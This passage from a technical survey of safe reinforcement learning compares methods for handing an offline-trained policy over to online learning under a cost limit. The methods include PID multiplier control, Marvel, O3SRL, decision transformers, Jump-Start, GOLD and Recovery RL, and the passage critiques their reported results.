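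- The integral term, K_I I, is dual ascent. It has to stay, because the other two fade when cost settles at the limit and the agent still needs a penalty to keep it there.
- The derivative term, K_D ∂, depends on how much cost has just risen. It ignores falls, so it never discourages the agent from becoming safer.

The example below assumes a limit of 20, a previous cost of 10, and gains of 0.005, 0.001 and 0.005 for the three terms in that order.

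| Round | Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | PID multiplier | Integral alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.050 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |

PID applies a penalty in round 1, before cost has crossed the limit. In round 2 its multiplier is more than ten times the one from dual ascent, and by round 5 it has dropped to zero, while the dual ascent multiplier is still at 0.032.

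Warm-starting the multiplier under PID control means choosing the initial value of the stored total I. With K_I = 0.001, starting the multiplier at 0.65 means setting I to 650, as if the agent had already exceeded its limit by that much. The previous cost also needs a sensible starting value. Stooke and colleagues set it to zero, so the first measurement counts as a sudden rise even if the offline policy's cost has not changed.

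Their experiments used Safety Gym robots that learned from scratch. Raising the integral gain alone made the oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, but it also lowered reward because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding a proportional term reduced excess cost in all four environments they tested, over a wide range of integral gains, and kept reward high. They also divided the whole policy objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier wouldn't cause oversized policy updates.

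Other results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and a plain Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In the paper's car navigation task, mean episode cost during training was 13.72 with PID control and 16.65 without, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID control, at 83 compared with about 64. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) criticises PID control because its gains are sensitive and need retuning for each environment. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that oscillation is still frequent in Lagrangian methods that learn from a replay buffer, such as SAC-Lag.

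### Marvel's adaptive gains

Marvel uses PID control with gains that change during learning. Let c_t be the measured cost in round t and e_t = c_t − d its distance from the limit. A tilde marks a running average that smooths out noise, and [x]₊ stands for x or zero, whichever is larger. The multiplier is then

$$\lambda_t = \big[\,I_t + K_d\,D_t + K_p\,\tilde e_t\,\big]_+,$$

$$\text{integral: } I_t = \big[\,K_i\,(c_t - d) + I_{t-1}\,\big]_+, \qquad \text{derivative: } D_t = \big[\,\tilde c_t - \tilde c_{t-m}\,\big]_+.$$

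The derivative term compares the smoothed cost with its value m rounds earlier, which makes it less sensitive to a single unlucky episode. After each update, Marvel adjusts the gains using the mean c̄ and standard deviation σ of recent smoothed costs:

$$K_p \leftarrow K_p\Big(1 + \eta_p\,\frac{\bar c - d}{\bar c}\Big), \qquad K_i \leftarrow K_i\Big(1 + \eta_i\,\frac{\bar c - d}{\bar c}\Big), \qquad K_d \leftarrow K_d\Big(1 + \eta_d\,\frac{\sigma}{\bar c}\Big).$$

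All three rates η are 0.05, and each gain must stay between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. When recent cost averages 40 against a limit of 20, the first two gains grow by 2.5% per update. When it averages 11, as the offline policy's cost does on BallCircle, they shrink by about 4%. The derivative gain can only grow, and Chen and colleagues suggest resetting it when conditions change.

At the handover, this schedule can weaken the controller too quickly. It raises the gains by at most 5% per update when cost is high, but has no such limit on cutting them when cost is low. At an average cost of 1, the formula cuts the gains by 95%, which takes them to their floor in a single update. If cost then jumps to 85, the proportional and integral gains take about 60 updates to return to their initial values. A cautious start therefore leaves the controller at its weakest just before cost might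 spike. Weak integral gain also slows the fall of a multiplier that is too high, so the schedule would be a poor way to correct an inherited value of 1500.

The published settings are also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that adaptive control is much faster than dual ascent. The initial integral gain is 0.00001, a tenth of the step size listed for dual ascent. If cost stayed at 85 and the multiplier were updated once per round, the adaptive controller would need nearly 130 updates to raise it to 0.65, compared with 100 for dual ascent. However, their pseudocode updates the multiplier inside an inner loop, so there may be many updates per round.

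With corrected critics, ordinary dual ascent took much longer than adaptive control to bring cost down. With fixed PID gains, cost fluctuated around the limit. The average was close to 20, but individual measurements often far exceeded it, a difference in excess cost that would not show in the average. Adaptive control without corrected critics did little better than a plain warm start.

Chen and colleagues also tried the PID gains from a public software library, which performed much worse than their own. Letting these gains adapt raised reward and steadied cost, so adaptation makes a poor initial choice less harmful. Varying the three rates between 0.01 and 0.5 made little difference by the end of training.

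### Marvel's results across tasks

The table compares Marvel with SAC-Lag trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues averaged each result over five random seeds, and the limit is 20 throughout. Offline training used CPQ except in the last two rows.

| Task | Marvel after a fifth of training: reward | Cost | Marvel at the end: reward | Cost | From scratch at the end: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
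| BallCircle | 580.3 | 19.2 | 603.9 | 19.8 | 241.7 | 10.9 |
| BallRun | 276.0 | 5.8 | 306.6 | 5.5 | 315.2 | 5.6 |
| CarCircle | 330.6 | 18.8 | 341.3 | 19.5 | 115.2 | 12.7 |
| CarRun | 537.9 | 17.0 | 547.5 | 18.2 | 293.5 | 7.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1343.6 | 19.2 | 1544.8 | 20.0 | 1074.3 | 28.8 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-Lag) | 621.1 | 19.2 | 552.3 | 15.2 | 241.7 | 10.9 |
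| CarRun (BEAR-Lag) | 410.3 | 60.0 | 510.5 | 19.2 | 293.5 | 7.2 |

Marvel does best on BallCircle and CarCircle, where it reached most of its final reward within the first fifth of training. On CarRun, it helped mainly by making the offline policy, which had a cost of 72, safe. On BallRun, it had no lasting advantage over training from scratch. On AntCircle, both methods' rewards were too low for the comparison to mean much.

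Chen and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that Marvel's cost stays below the limit in all environments. On CarRun with BEAR-Lag, the offline policy had a cost of 17, and Marvel's cost was 60 a fifth of the way through online training. They also mention an early spike in cost that these two checkpoints don't show. On AntRun, which is not in the table, Marvel barely improved either reward or cost.

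Changing the starting policy made little difference to the outcome. On BallCircle, Marvel reached a reward of 605.4 when it started from an offline policy with a reward of 446. That is almost the same as it reached from the weaker policy in the table, although its final cost of 20.9 was slightly over the limit. Most of the rival methods also used adaptive control, so Marvel's lead over them is better evidence that correcting the critics helps than that its controller does.

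### Correction comes after the cost

A feedback controller can respond only to costs the agent has already incurred. After it raises the multiplier, the agent's behaviour does not change until the policy has been updated enough times to adjust.

The derivative term helps when cost climbs gradually. In a Safety Gym task with a limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues found that it removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost while cost was still below the limit. The slower rise gives an operator time to step in. But if one policy update takes cost from 11 to 100, the derivative term can't respond until the episodes at 100 are over. It fades once cost stops rising, even if cost stays at 100.

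The size of the derivative gain also matters. At Marvel's initial value of 0.00001, a rise of 89 in cost adds less than 0.001 to a multiplier that should be around 0.65. A much larger gain would make the multiplier react strongly to noise. If cost alternates between 10 and 20 with no trend, the derivative term increases the penalty after each rise but doesn't reduce it after a fall, so an agent within its limit is permanently penalized. Smoothing reduces this effect but delays the response.

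Only starting the multiplier above zero, or setting the controller's limit below the true one, can discourage costly behaviour before the first violation. Both give up reward if the danger turns out to be small.

### Choosing the multiplier offline

If a log contains enough information to learn a safe policy, it may also contain enough to choose the multiplier. Chemingui and colleagues do this with O3SRL, which treats offline training as a game between a policy that maximises the Lagrangian and a multiplier that minimises it. Their practical version considers only a few candidate multipliers, usually five between 0 and 5, and repeats these steps:

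1. It draws a candidate λ at random according to its current probability P(λ).
2. It subtracts the weighted cost from each logged reward and trains the policy on the result for ten updates, using an ordinary offline algorithm.
3. It estimates the value V of the policy under this combined reward and changes the candidate's probability:

$$P(\lambda) \;\propto\; P(\lambda)\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\, V / P(\lambda)\big).$$

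This rule, called EXP3, makes a candidate multiplier less likely when the policy's combined value under it is high. When the policy's cost is over the limit, larger multipliers produce lower combined values, so they gain probability relative to smaller ones. When the cost is under the limit, smaller multipliers gain probability instead. Dividing by P(λ) compensates for candidates the algorithm rarely draws. EXP3 is a no-regret algorithm, so its average performance approaches that of the best single candidate.

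Keeping the multiplier fixed works badly. On DroneCircle with a limit of 20, Chemingui and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the five candidate values. The costs, converted from their normalised scores, were about 91, 87, 56, 0.8 and 0, none of them near 20. O3SRL had a cost of about 7 and earned slightly more reward than the best safe candidate.

With a strict cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks. It also stayed within a limit of 10 on six of seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. However, it tends to stay well below the limit. On BallCircle it used 6% of the permitted cost, but still earned nearly twice the reward of the two other methods that stayed within the limit.

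The theory offers less support than these results do. Chemingui and colleagues prove that O3SRL comes close to the solution of the game, but part of the error depends on how finely the candidates divide the range. With five candidates and γ = 0.99, that part alone is 20 in units of the combined value. The proof also applies to an average over all the policies produced in training, whereas the experiments keep only the last one.

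They also argue that capping the multiplier doesn't change the solution, but this is true only if the cap is above λ\*. With a lower cap, each extra unit of cost adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, so the penalized objective favors exceeding the limit. Their experiments on DroneCircle show this. With a cap of 2, cost was 13 times the limit of 5. A cap of 5 reduced cost to 0.23 times the limit, with a reward of 0.49. A cap of 10 reduced cost to zero, but reward fell to 0.37.

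The right cap also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it separately for each environment by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1000 and keeping the largest that preserves more than 75% of the unpenalised reward. Even a loose cap would help when online learning begins, because it rules out values like 1500.

Chemingui and colleagues leave the move to online learning for future work. O3SRL trains its critic on a combination of reward and cost, so it has no separate cost critic for SAC-Lag to start from. The move would therefore require fitting two new critics for O3SRL's final policy, which would change the scale of the predictions and possibly the multiplier that suits them.

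### Policies that take the limit as an input

Another option is to train a policy that takes the cost limit as an input and so needs no multiplier. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions, a target for the reward still to earn, and a target for the cost the agent may still incur. If the ball starts with a cost target of 20 and spends one step outside its zone, the target for the next step is 19.

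The two targets can conflict, for instance when the operator asks for more reward than any logged episode earned at that cost. Liu and colleagues therefore add training examples that pair such requests with the actions of the most rewarding safe episode. On five tasks with a limit of 10, CDT's average cost was 0.72 of the limit, compared with 1.54 without these examples. The agent's cost largely followed whatever target they set, without retraining.

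This flexibility depends on the log, which in their experiments held episodes collected under many different limits. CDT also often fails to meet strict limits. When Chemingui and colleagues tested it at a limit of 5, it met the limit on only two of eight tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested whether online learning could improve such a model by fine-tuning a CDT on new experience, again with a limit of 20.

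| Task | Offline reward | Offline cost | Fine-tuned reward | Fine-tuned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 521.7 | 18.3 | 468.7 | 9.3 |
| BallRun | 448.5 | 48.5 | 449.0 | 50.3 |
| CarCircle | 328.7 | 18.1 | 320.2 | 23.1 |
| CarRun | 553.9 | 25.1 | 542.0 | 23.3 |
| AntCircle | 221.6 | 54.7 | 161.2 | 36.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1358.0 | 24.3 | 1536.7 | 3.9 |

Only HalfCheetah improved in both respects. Four of the six fine-tuned policies exceeded the limit, including the one for CarCircle, which had met the limit before fine-tuning. So the handover problem remains even without the multiplier. But the test may not be fair to sequence models, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the fine-tuning procedure for CDT.

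*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also takes the cost limit as an input. At each step it proposes several actions, and a separate critic rejects those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. Cost here is the total torque on a simulated robot's motors, which wears them out. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-cost episodes from a HalfCheetah log, then set limits below the cost of any remaining episode.

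After offline training, the model exceeded all five of the new cost limits. With a limit of 3,700, its average cost was 4,046. During fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model a stricter limit than the one they wanted, labelled each new episode with its actual cost, added it to the data and trained the model again. After 200 new episodes, average cost was within every limit they tested, including 3,656 for the limit of 3,700.

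Two hundred episodes is far fewer than the 1,500 in Chen and colleagues' BallCircle run, but the task was easier in two ways. Every movement uses torque, so every logged step carries information about cost, whereas collisions and boundary crossings are much rarer in a log. The model also only had to reduce its total cost by about a tenth. The averages come from before and after fine-tuning, so they leave out the cost of the 200 episodes in between. If each of those episodes had cost as much as the offline model did at the 3,700 limit, their total excess cost would have been about 69,000. Asking for stricter limits probably kept the actual excess lower.

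## Distilling an offline guide into a new online policy

Plain warm starts and Marvel both change the offline policy from the first online update, so a misleading critic can quickly destroy what the agent learned from the log. Another approach freezes the offline policy and has it act as a guide for the first part of each episode. A new policy then takes over and learns from what follows.

### Letting the guide act first

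Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) developed this scheme in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* for tasks without a cost limit. When they paired a moderately good policy with an untrained critic and continued training, the critic's poor signals made the policy lose what it had learned. Jump-Start never updates the guide. In an episode of H steps, the guide chooses the first h actions and the new policy chooses the rest. The guide horizon h starts at H and shrinks each time the two policies together reach a set level of performance, so the new policy learns the task from the end backward. A variant draws h at random for each episode.

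The method helps most when rewards are hard to find. In a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, it succeeded in 91% of attempts, while the same learning algorithm without a guide never succeeded. Its theory requires the guide to visit the states that the best policy would visit, but allows it to act badly there. This condition is weaker than the one in Marvel's theorem, which also concerns actions. However, the theory covers only reward, and a guide can visit all of those states while incurring a very high safety cost.

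A long guide horizon does limit how much cost an untrained policy can add, because that policy controls only H − h steps. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and the guide's usual episode cost C_g accrues evenly over the episode. Then

$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \frac{h}{H}\,C_g + (H - h).$$

The BallCircle policy of Chen and colleagues has a cost of 11 over 200 steps. For this policy, a guide horizon of 191 gives a bound of 19.5, just inside the limit of 20. A horizon of 150 raises the bound to 58, so the new policy has to keep the cost down itself for almost the whole handover.

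Shrinking the horizon can also disrupt learning. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each cut changes the states in which the new policy takes over, and that unfamiliar states can undo what it has learned. Yu and colleagues tested Jump-Start with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 30 on simulated robotic hands. Several versions with a stepped schedule fluctuated widely or got sharply worse during training. Learning was steadier when they drew the horizon at random below a cap that fell gradually to zero.

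### GOLD, step by step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Online Distillation*, adapted Jump-Start to tasks with costs and called the result GOLD. They had noticed that safe agents trained from scratch often got stuck among hazards. The replay buffer then filled up with the same few states, and the agent learned to treat them as the best available. GOLD works as follows:

1. A decision transformer learns to imitate expert logs. This sequence model reads the last 20 steps, each described by a state, an action and the reward still to come, and predicts the next action. It has no cost target, unlike the constrained decision transformer of Liu and colleagues.
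2. GOLD freezes the transformer, which then acts for the first h steps of each online episode. A small new network acts for the rest.
3. The transitions from both policies go into one replay buffer.
4. The small network and its critic train on batches from the buffer, using an algorithm called implicit Q-learning.
5. GOLD moves to the next guide horizon on a preset list. Its pseudocode omits the performance test that Jump-Start applies before this step.

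The simulated tasks used logs of about 100,000 episodes each, recorded from reinforcement learning agents that stood in for human experts. For driving, Li and colleagues used about 10,000 episodes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

GOLD's small network learns from the guide only indirectly, through the guide's transitions in the buffer and the states in which the guide hands over control, whereas distillation usually means training a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. The small network takes 0.03 seconds to make 100 decisions, compared with 0.31 for the transformer, and this speed matters in a moving car.

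GOLD has no Lagrange multiplier. It folds cost into the reward with a fixed weight,

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \lambda\, c,$$

where λ has to be negative for cost to count as a penalty. One advantage is that the penalty applies from the first online episode, when a multiplier that starts at zero would still have no effect. The drawback is that nothing ties the agent's cost to the limit. If cost settles at twice the limit, the weight stays the same. Li and colleagues say that GOLD keeps cost below a threshold, but they give neither the threshold nor the weight as a number.

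### Two policies, one buffer

SAC-Lag's critics evaluate the current policy. If the guide controls 180 of 200 steps, nine tenths of the new transitions contain the guide's actions, so the critics' estimates for the new policy's actions are mostly extrapolation, as they would be with a fixed log.

Implicit Q-learning avoids asking about actions that nobody took. It fits a state value V(s) to the values of recorded actions only, with the loss

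$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

and trains the critic towards r + γV(s′), with the penalised reward as r. With τ at 0.9, this works like FISOR's asymmetric loss in reverse, so V settles near the value of the better recorded actions. Li and colleagues conclude that the critic then corresponds to the optimal policy. More precisely, it approximates the best behaviour in the buffer, which may be well short of optimal.

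To test this choice, they replaced implicit Q-learning with CVPO, a constrained online method whose critics evaluate the current policy. Reward was lower in all nine tasks, and cost was higher in seven. The driving task gives the best evidence that mixed data is the reason. Without a guide, CVPO's reward there was far higher than implicit Q-learning's (113 against 26), but with a guide it was lower (116 against 144). On Car-Circle, a car version of the circle task, implicit Q-learning was already ahead without a guide, so mixed data can't explain all of its lead there.

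### What GOLD achieved

The table gives reward and then cost for the guide, for two methods trained from scratch, and for GOLD.

| Task | Guide | Implicit Q-learning from scratch | CVPO from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450.3 / 40.4 | 630.7 / 17.5 | 502.5 / 7.4 | 688.3 / 3.2 |
| Car-Goal | 16.4 / 49.9 | 22.8 / 20.4 | 19.8 / 24.3 | 30.5 / 10.8 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 8.8 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
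| Point-Push | 4.6 / 45.4 | 5.3 / 34.1 | 2.5 / 19.3 | 8.0 / 20.4 |
| Waymo driving | 133.5 / 1.25 | 26.3 / 2.57 | 113.5 / 1.05 | 143.7 / 1.15 |

GOLD earned more reward than either method trained from scratch on all nine tasks, including four that are not in the table. It also had the lowest cost of the three on seven of the eight Safety Gym and Bullet Safety Gym tasks. On Car-Circle, the distilled policy's cost was less than a tenth of its guide's.

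The driving results are more mixed, because GOLD reached its destination more often but did not drive more safely. The agent had to cross scenes in the MetaDrive simulator while other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. GOLD succeeded in 73% of scenes, compared with 54% for its guide and 58% for CVPO from scratch. Li and colleagues describe the CVPO agent as mainly dodging other cars, which made its turns jerky or overcautious. But GOLD's average cost was 1.15, slightly higher than CVPO's 1.05. A version of GOLD guided by a simpler imitation policy had an average cost of 1.03 and succeeded in 63% of scenes. These cost differences mean little, since the standard deviations were about 2.

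### Whether the guide leads to safe states

Li and colleagues partly justify the design by saying that the guide takes the agent to "relatively safe" states, from which it can explore and learn about costs in detail. Their results give little support to this. On all eight Safety Gym and Bullet Safety Gym tasks, the guide had a higher cost and a lower reward than implicit Q-learning trained from scratch. Li and colleagues describe the experts behind the logs as meeting the cost requirements, so the transformer seems to have learned to move like the experts without learning to be as safe.

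Early in the handover, the cost comes mainly from the guide. If Car-Circle had a cost limit of 20, each episode in which the guide did nearly all the acting would exceed it by about 20. Over 50 such episodes, the excess would total about 1,000, almost none of which the new policy could have caused.

A state's safety also depends on which policy acts next. A skilled guide policy can drive fast along the edge of a permitted zone and brake in time. If it hands over control while driving fast near the edge, a new policy may lack the skill to brake in time. The new policy could well be safer starting from rest at the beginning of an episode.

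GOLD may work partly because its guide reaches dangerous states. The guide leads the agent into collisions, which expert logs lack, and the small network learns to avoid them. The distilled policy can therefore end up much safer than its guide, but the agent has to experience those collisions during the handover.

### The same idea with the opposite result

Chen and colleagues thought it unfair to compare Marvel with GOLD's large model, so they tested Jump-Start instead, with their offline policy as the guide and their adaptive control of the multiplier. They also tested policy expansion, which keeps the same frozen policy but chooses between its action and the new policy's at every step. The table shows reward, then cost, which has a limit of 20.

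| Task | Offline policy | Jump-Start after a fifth of training | Jump-Start at the end | Policy expansion after a fifth | Policy expansion at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | −7.6 / 137.5 | 1.6 / 165.4 | 0.0 / 119.7 | −4.3 / 39.9 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | −120.5 / 37.2 | 174.0 / 92.1 | 270.3 / 42.9 | −555.6 / 88.8 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 2.4 / 36.3 | 1.1 / 130.0 | −0.5 / 69.4 | −12.6 / 142.9 |
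| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | −186.4 / 140.8 | 126.6 / 128.2 | −183.6 / 112.5 | 153.0 / 38.8 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 1.9 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 27.6 / 3.8 | −70.6 / 0.0 | −155.6 / 0.2 |

On the four ball and car tasks, both methods far exceeded the limit at both checkpoints. The only good result came from policy expansion, which slightly outscored Marvel on AntCircle. The failure on CarCircle is especially hard to reconcile with GOLD's strong result on a task of the same name.

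The BallCircle cost of 137.5 also shows how little the guide was doing by then, unless Chen and colleagues measured the new policy alone. If the guide behaved as usual, it contributed at most 11 of that cost, so the new policy must have controlled at least 127 of the 200 steps.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict:

- Chen and colleagues trained the new policy with SAC-Lag, whose critics cope badly with mixed data. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GOLD's CVPO version had a similar handicap and still reached a reward of 613.7 at a cost of 3.9 on Car-Circle.
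- GOLD's guides learned from far more expert data. But its Car-Circle guide was much less safe than the BallCircle policy. A simpler GOLD guide with a reward of 366.9 and a cost of 41.4 also produced a good final policy.
- GOLD penalised cost from the start, while Chen and colleagues' multiplier had to grow. If it started at zero, updated once per round and faced a steady cost of 137, it would have passed 0.65, the value that suits BallCircle, by about round 80. By round 500 it would have been above 5. So a weak penalty may explain the early cost but probably not the final 165.4.
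- Chen and colleagues write that all the methods they compare start from the offline policy and critics. If that includes the new policy in Jump-Start, it inherited the distorted critics that Marvel corrects. GOLD's small network started with a new critic.
- Online training on BallCircle was short. Five hundred rounds of three episodes come to 300,000 steps, although Chen and colleagues put the total at 120,000. Uchendu and colleagues allowed up to a million steps in their maze and hand-manipulation tasks. Chen and colleagues' list of settings has no schedule for the guide horizon, and a guide that withdraws too early leaves an untrained policy in control.

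The short training can't be the main cause, because SAC-Lag trained from scratch without a guide for the same 500 rounds ended within the limit and earned far more reward. The most likely reasons seem to be the inherited critics or SAC-Lag's trouble with mixed data. The unstable Jump-Start runs of Yu and colleagues also used SAC-Lag. Running both learning algorithms with the same guide, schedule and number of steps would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

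### A guide that learned where violations were permitted

One remedy for an unsafe guide is to train it for safety alone. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) does this in a laboratory or simulator where violations are acceptable. The guide learns by interaction instead of from a log, and it never sees the later task's reward. It earns an artificial reward for moving as far as possible at each step, subject to a cost limit, so it learns to explore widely and safely.

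Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task if three conditions hold. The available actions must be the same, the laboratory's cost limit must be at least as strict, and whatever the guide can't observe must not affect cost. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since even a simulator with slightly wrong friction violates it. They acknowledge that the guide may offer no useful protection in that case.

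The new policy, which they call the student, also has an explicit incentive to imitate the guide. Its reward becomes

$$r + \omega \log \frac{\pi_g(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

plus a term for randomness, where π_g is the guide and π the student. The added term is positive for actions the guide favours more than the student does. Yang and colleagues set ω equal to the Lagrange multiplier, so the pull towards the guide strengthens when the student is over the limit and fades once it is safe.

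They compared two ways of sharing control. In the first, the guide chooses a steadily smaller share of the actions over training, much as in Jump-Start. The second reverses Jump-Start's order, so the student starts every episode and the guide takes over for the rest of it at the first step with any cost. Because the guide steps in only after an unsafe step, this method suits a limit that tolerates a few such steps but not one that allows none.

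Much of the data still comes from the guide, so the method weights each transition by the student's probability of taking the action divided by the probability under the policy that took it. If the student would choose an action a tenth as often, that transition counts about a tenth as much, with the weights kept within set bounds.

In three Safety Gym navigation tasks, each run with ten random seeds, the rescue version stayed safe throughout training. The only other method that did so used a guide already trained on the target task, and the policy it produced was not safe on its own. The version that steadily reduces the guide's share was unsafe in the two harder tasks, which suggests that GOLD's similar schedule may also be unsafe. SAC-Lag was also unsafe when it started from a policy pretrained in the laboratory.

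The student needed data from both its own actions and the guide's. When only the student acted, it broke the limit early in training. When only the guide acted, every episode was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. A new policy apparently has to make some of its own mistakes, and the guide's rescue keeps them small. The comparison leaves out the violations during the guide's own training, which is reasonable for a simulator but less so for a laboratory with real robots.

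### Making the guide safer beforehand

When no such laboratory is available, the log alone may be enough to make an unsafe policy safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts a trained policy using preferences between whole episodes. It needs no online interaction, so it causes no violations while it learns, but it does not address the handover to online learning.

It starts from a policy that imitates high-reward episodes whatever their cost. It then takes 100 episodes that are safe and rewarding, and 20 with very high cost. For each state in a safe episode, the recorded action a⁺ counts as preferred, and an action a⁻ drawn from the current policy counts as worse. The loss is

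$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - w \log \pi(a^+|s), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}.$$

Here π_ref is the original policy, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β and w are fixed weights. The first term makes the preferred action more likely relative to the other, compared with the original policy. The second term trains the policy to imitate the safe episodes. In unsafe episodes, the recorded action instead counts as the worse one, and the imitation term drops out.

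The assumption about which action is worse is often wrong. On HalfCheetah, the share of comparisons with contradictory safety labels fell only from about 70% to 62% during training. Verma and colleagues rely on the imitation term to limit the effect of this noise, and without that term, reward collapsed within 10,000 steps.

PREFINE brought cost within the limit on 11 of 12 tasks. On BallCircle, cost fell from 3.73 times the limit to 0.35, while normalised reward fell from 0.89 to 0.71. Simply imitating the safe episodes gave about the same reward, but its cost was twice as high. On CarCircle, PREFINE reduced cost from 4.58 times the limit to 1.23, still over the limit, and reward fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Imitation did better there, with a reward of 0.77 and a cost of 1.17. Because the preferences came from recorded costs, these experiments don't test whether people's judgements would work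 as well.

PREFINE produces a policy but no cost critic or multiplier, so SAC-Lag would need both before it could continue training from that policy. A Jump-Start guide needs neither, because it only has to choose actions. Using PREFINE to prepare the guide could reduce the safety cost of the early episodes, which the guide mostly controls, but Verma and colleagues did not try this.

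## Choosing each action between the old policy and the new one

Jump-Start and GOLD set in advance how long the guide policy acts, even if it stops in a dangerous state. A more flexible scheme gets a proposed action from each policy at every step and executes one of the two. Its safety depends on the predictions used to choose between them, which differ considerably across published methods.

### A policy that only avoids danger

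*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits the agent into two policies. The task policy learns to earn reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy learns only to lower the risk of a violation, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that looks too dangerous. As in Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the cost is 1 for a violation that ends the episode, such as toppling a block, and 0 otherwise.

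A risk critic determines which policy acts. It trains towards the target

$$c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a'),$$

where the factor 1 − c removes everything after a violation. Without discounting, Q_risk would be the probability that the episode ends in a violation. The agent executes the task policy's action a if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε, and the recovery policy's action otherwise. The Conservative Safety Critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues screen actions in a similar way, but they redraw from the same policy when an action fails, which is little help if all its likely actions are dangerous.

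The discount factor γ_risk and the threshold ε determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a violation is certain to happen in k steps, the risk is γ_risk to the power k. On a surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, so even a perfect critic would trigger the switch at most five steps ahead. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but they found that raising it too far spreads the predicted risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart.

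Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from a log before the task policy takes its first step. The log must contain violations, but it doesn't have to show the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced violations deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task in which a gripper pulls one block out from among others, the log held 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations, though a log of 1,000 transitions was enough. Without this pretraining, the method did much worse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy once online learning began had a much smaller effect.

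The task policy also needs training data that records the actions it proposed, even when the recovery policy overrides them. Suppose the task policy proposes a push forward and the recovery policy pulls back instead. If the buffer recorded the pull, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed push with the outcome of the pull, so the task policy learns that a dangerous push makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

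Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing successes by violations over all of training, after adding 1 to each count. This score includes early violations, which a measure of only the final policy would leave out. But because it is a ratio, 1,000 successes with 100 violations score slightly better than 100 successes with 10. They report scores 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about three times higher on the surgical robot, where they ran each method three times.

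The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block task, at least 95% happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. On the surgical robot, all happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had given no warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the first pattern encouraging, because the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor. But at their settings for the block task, the warning comes at most four to six steps before a violation that is certain to happen, which may be too late for a person to react.

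### Recovery for a robot that can already do the task

The task policy in Recovery RL mostly learns from scratch. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies Recovery RL's idea to a robot arm that has already learned its task from demonstrations and continues to learn online. The paper focuses on failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken glass or an object knocked out of reach.

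One method replaces the risk critic with a world model, a set of neural networks that predicts what will happen next. Before each action, the world model simulates the task policy for a few steps and adds up the discounted predictions of failure. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay frozen during online learning, because failures are too rare to provide much new training data. But if the improving task policy reaches states missing from the demonstrations, the frozen model can't correct its prediction errors there.

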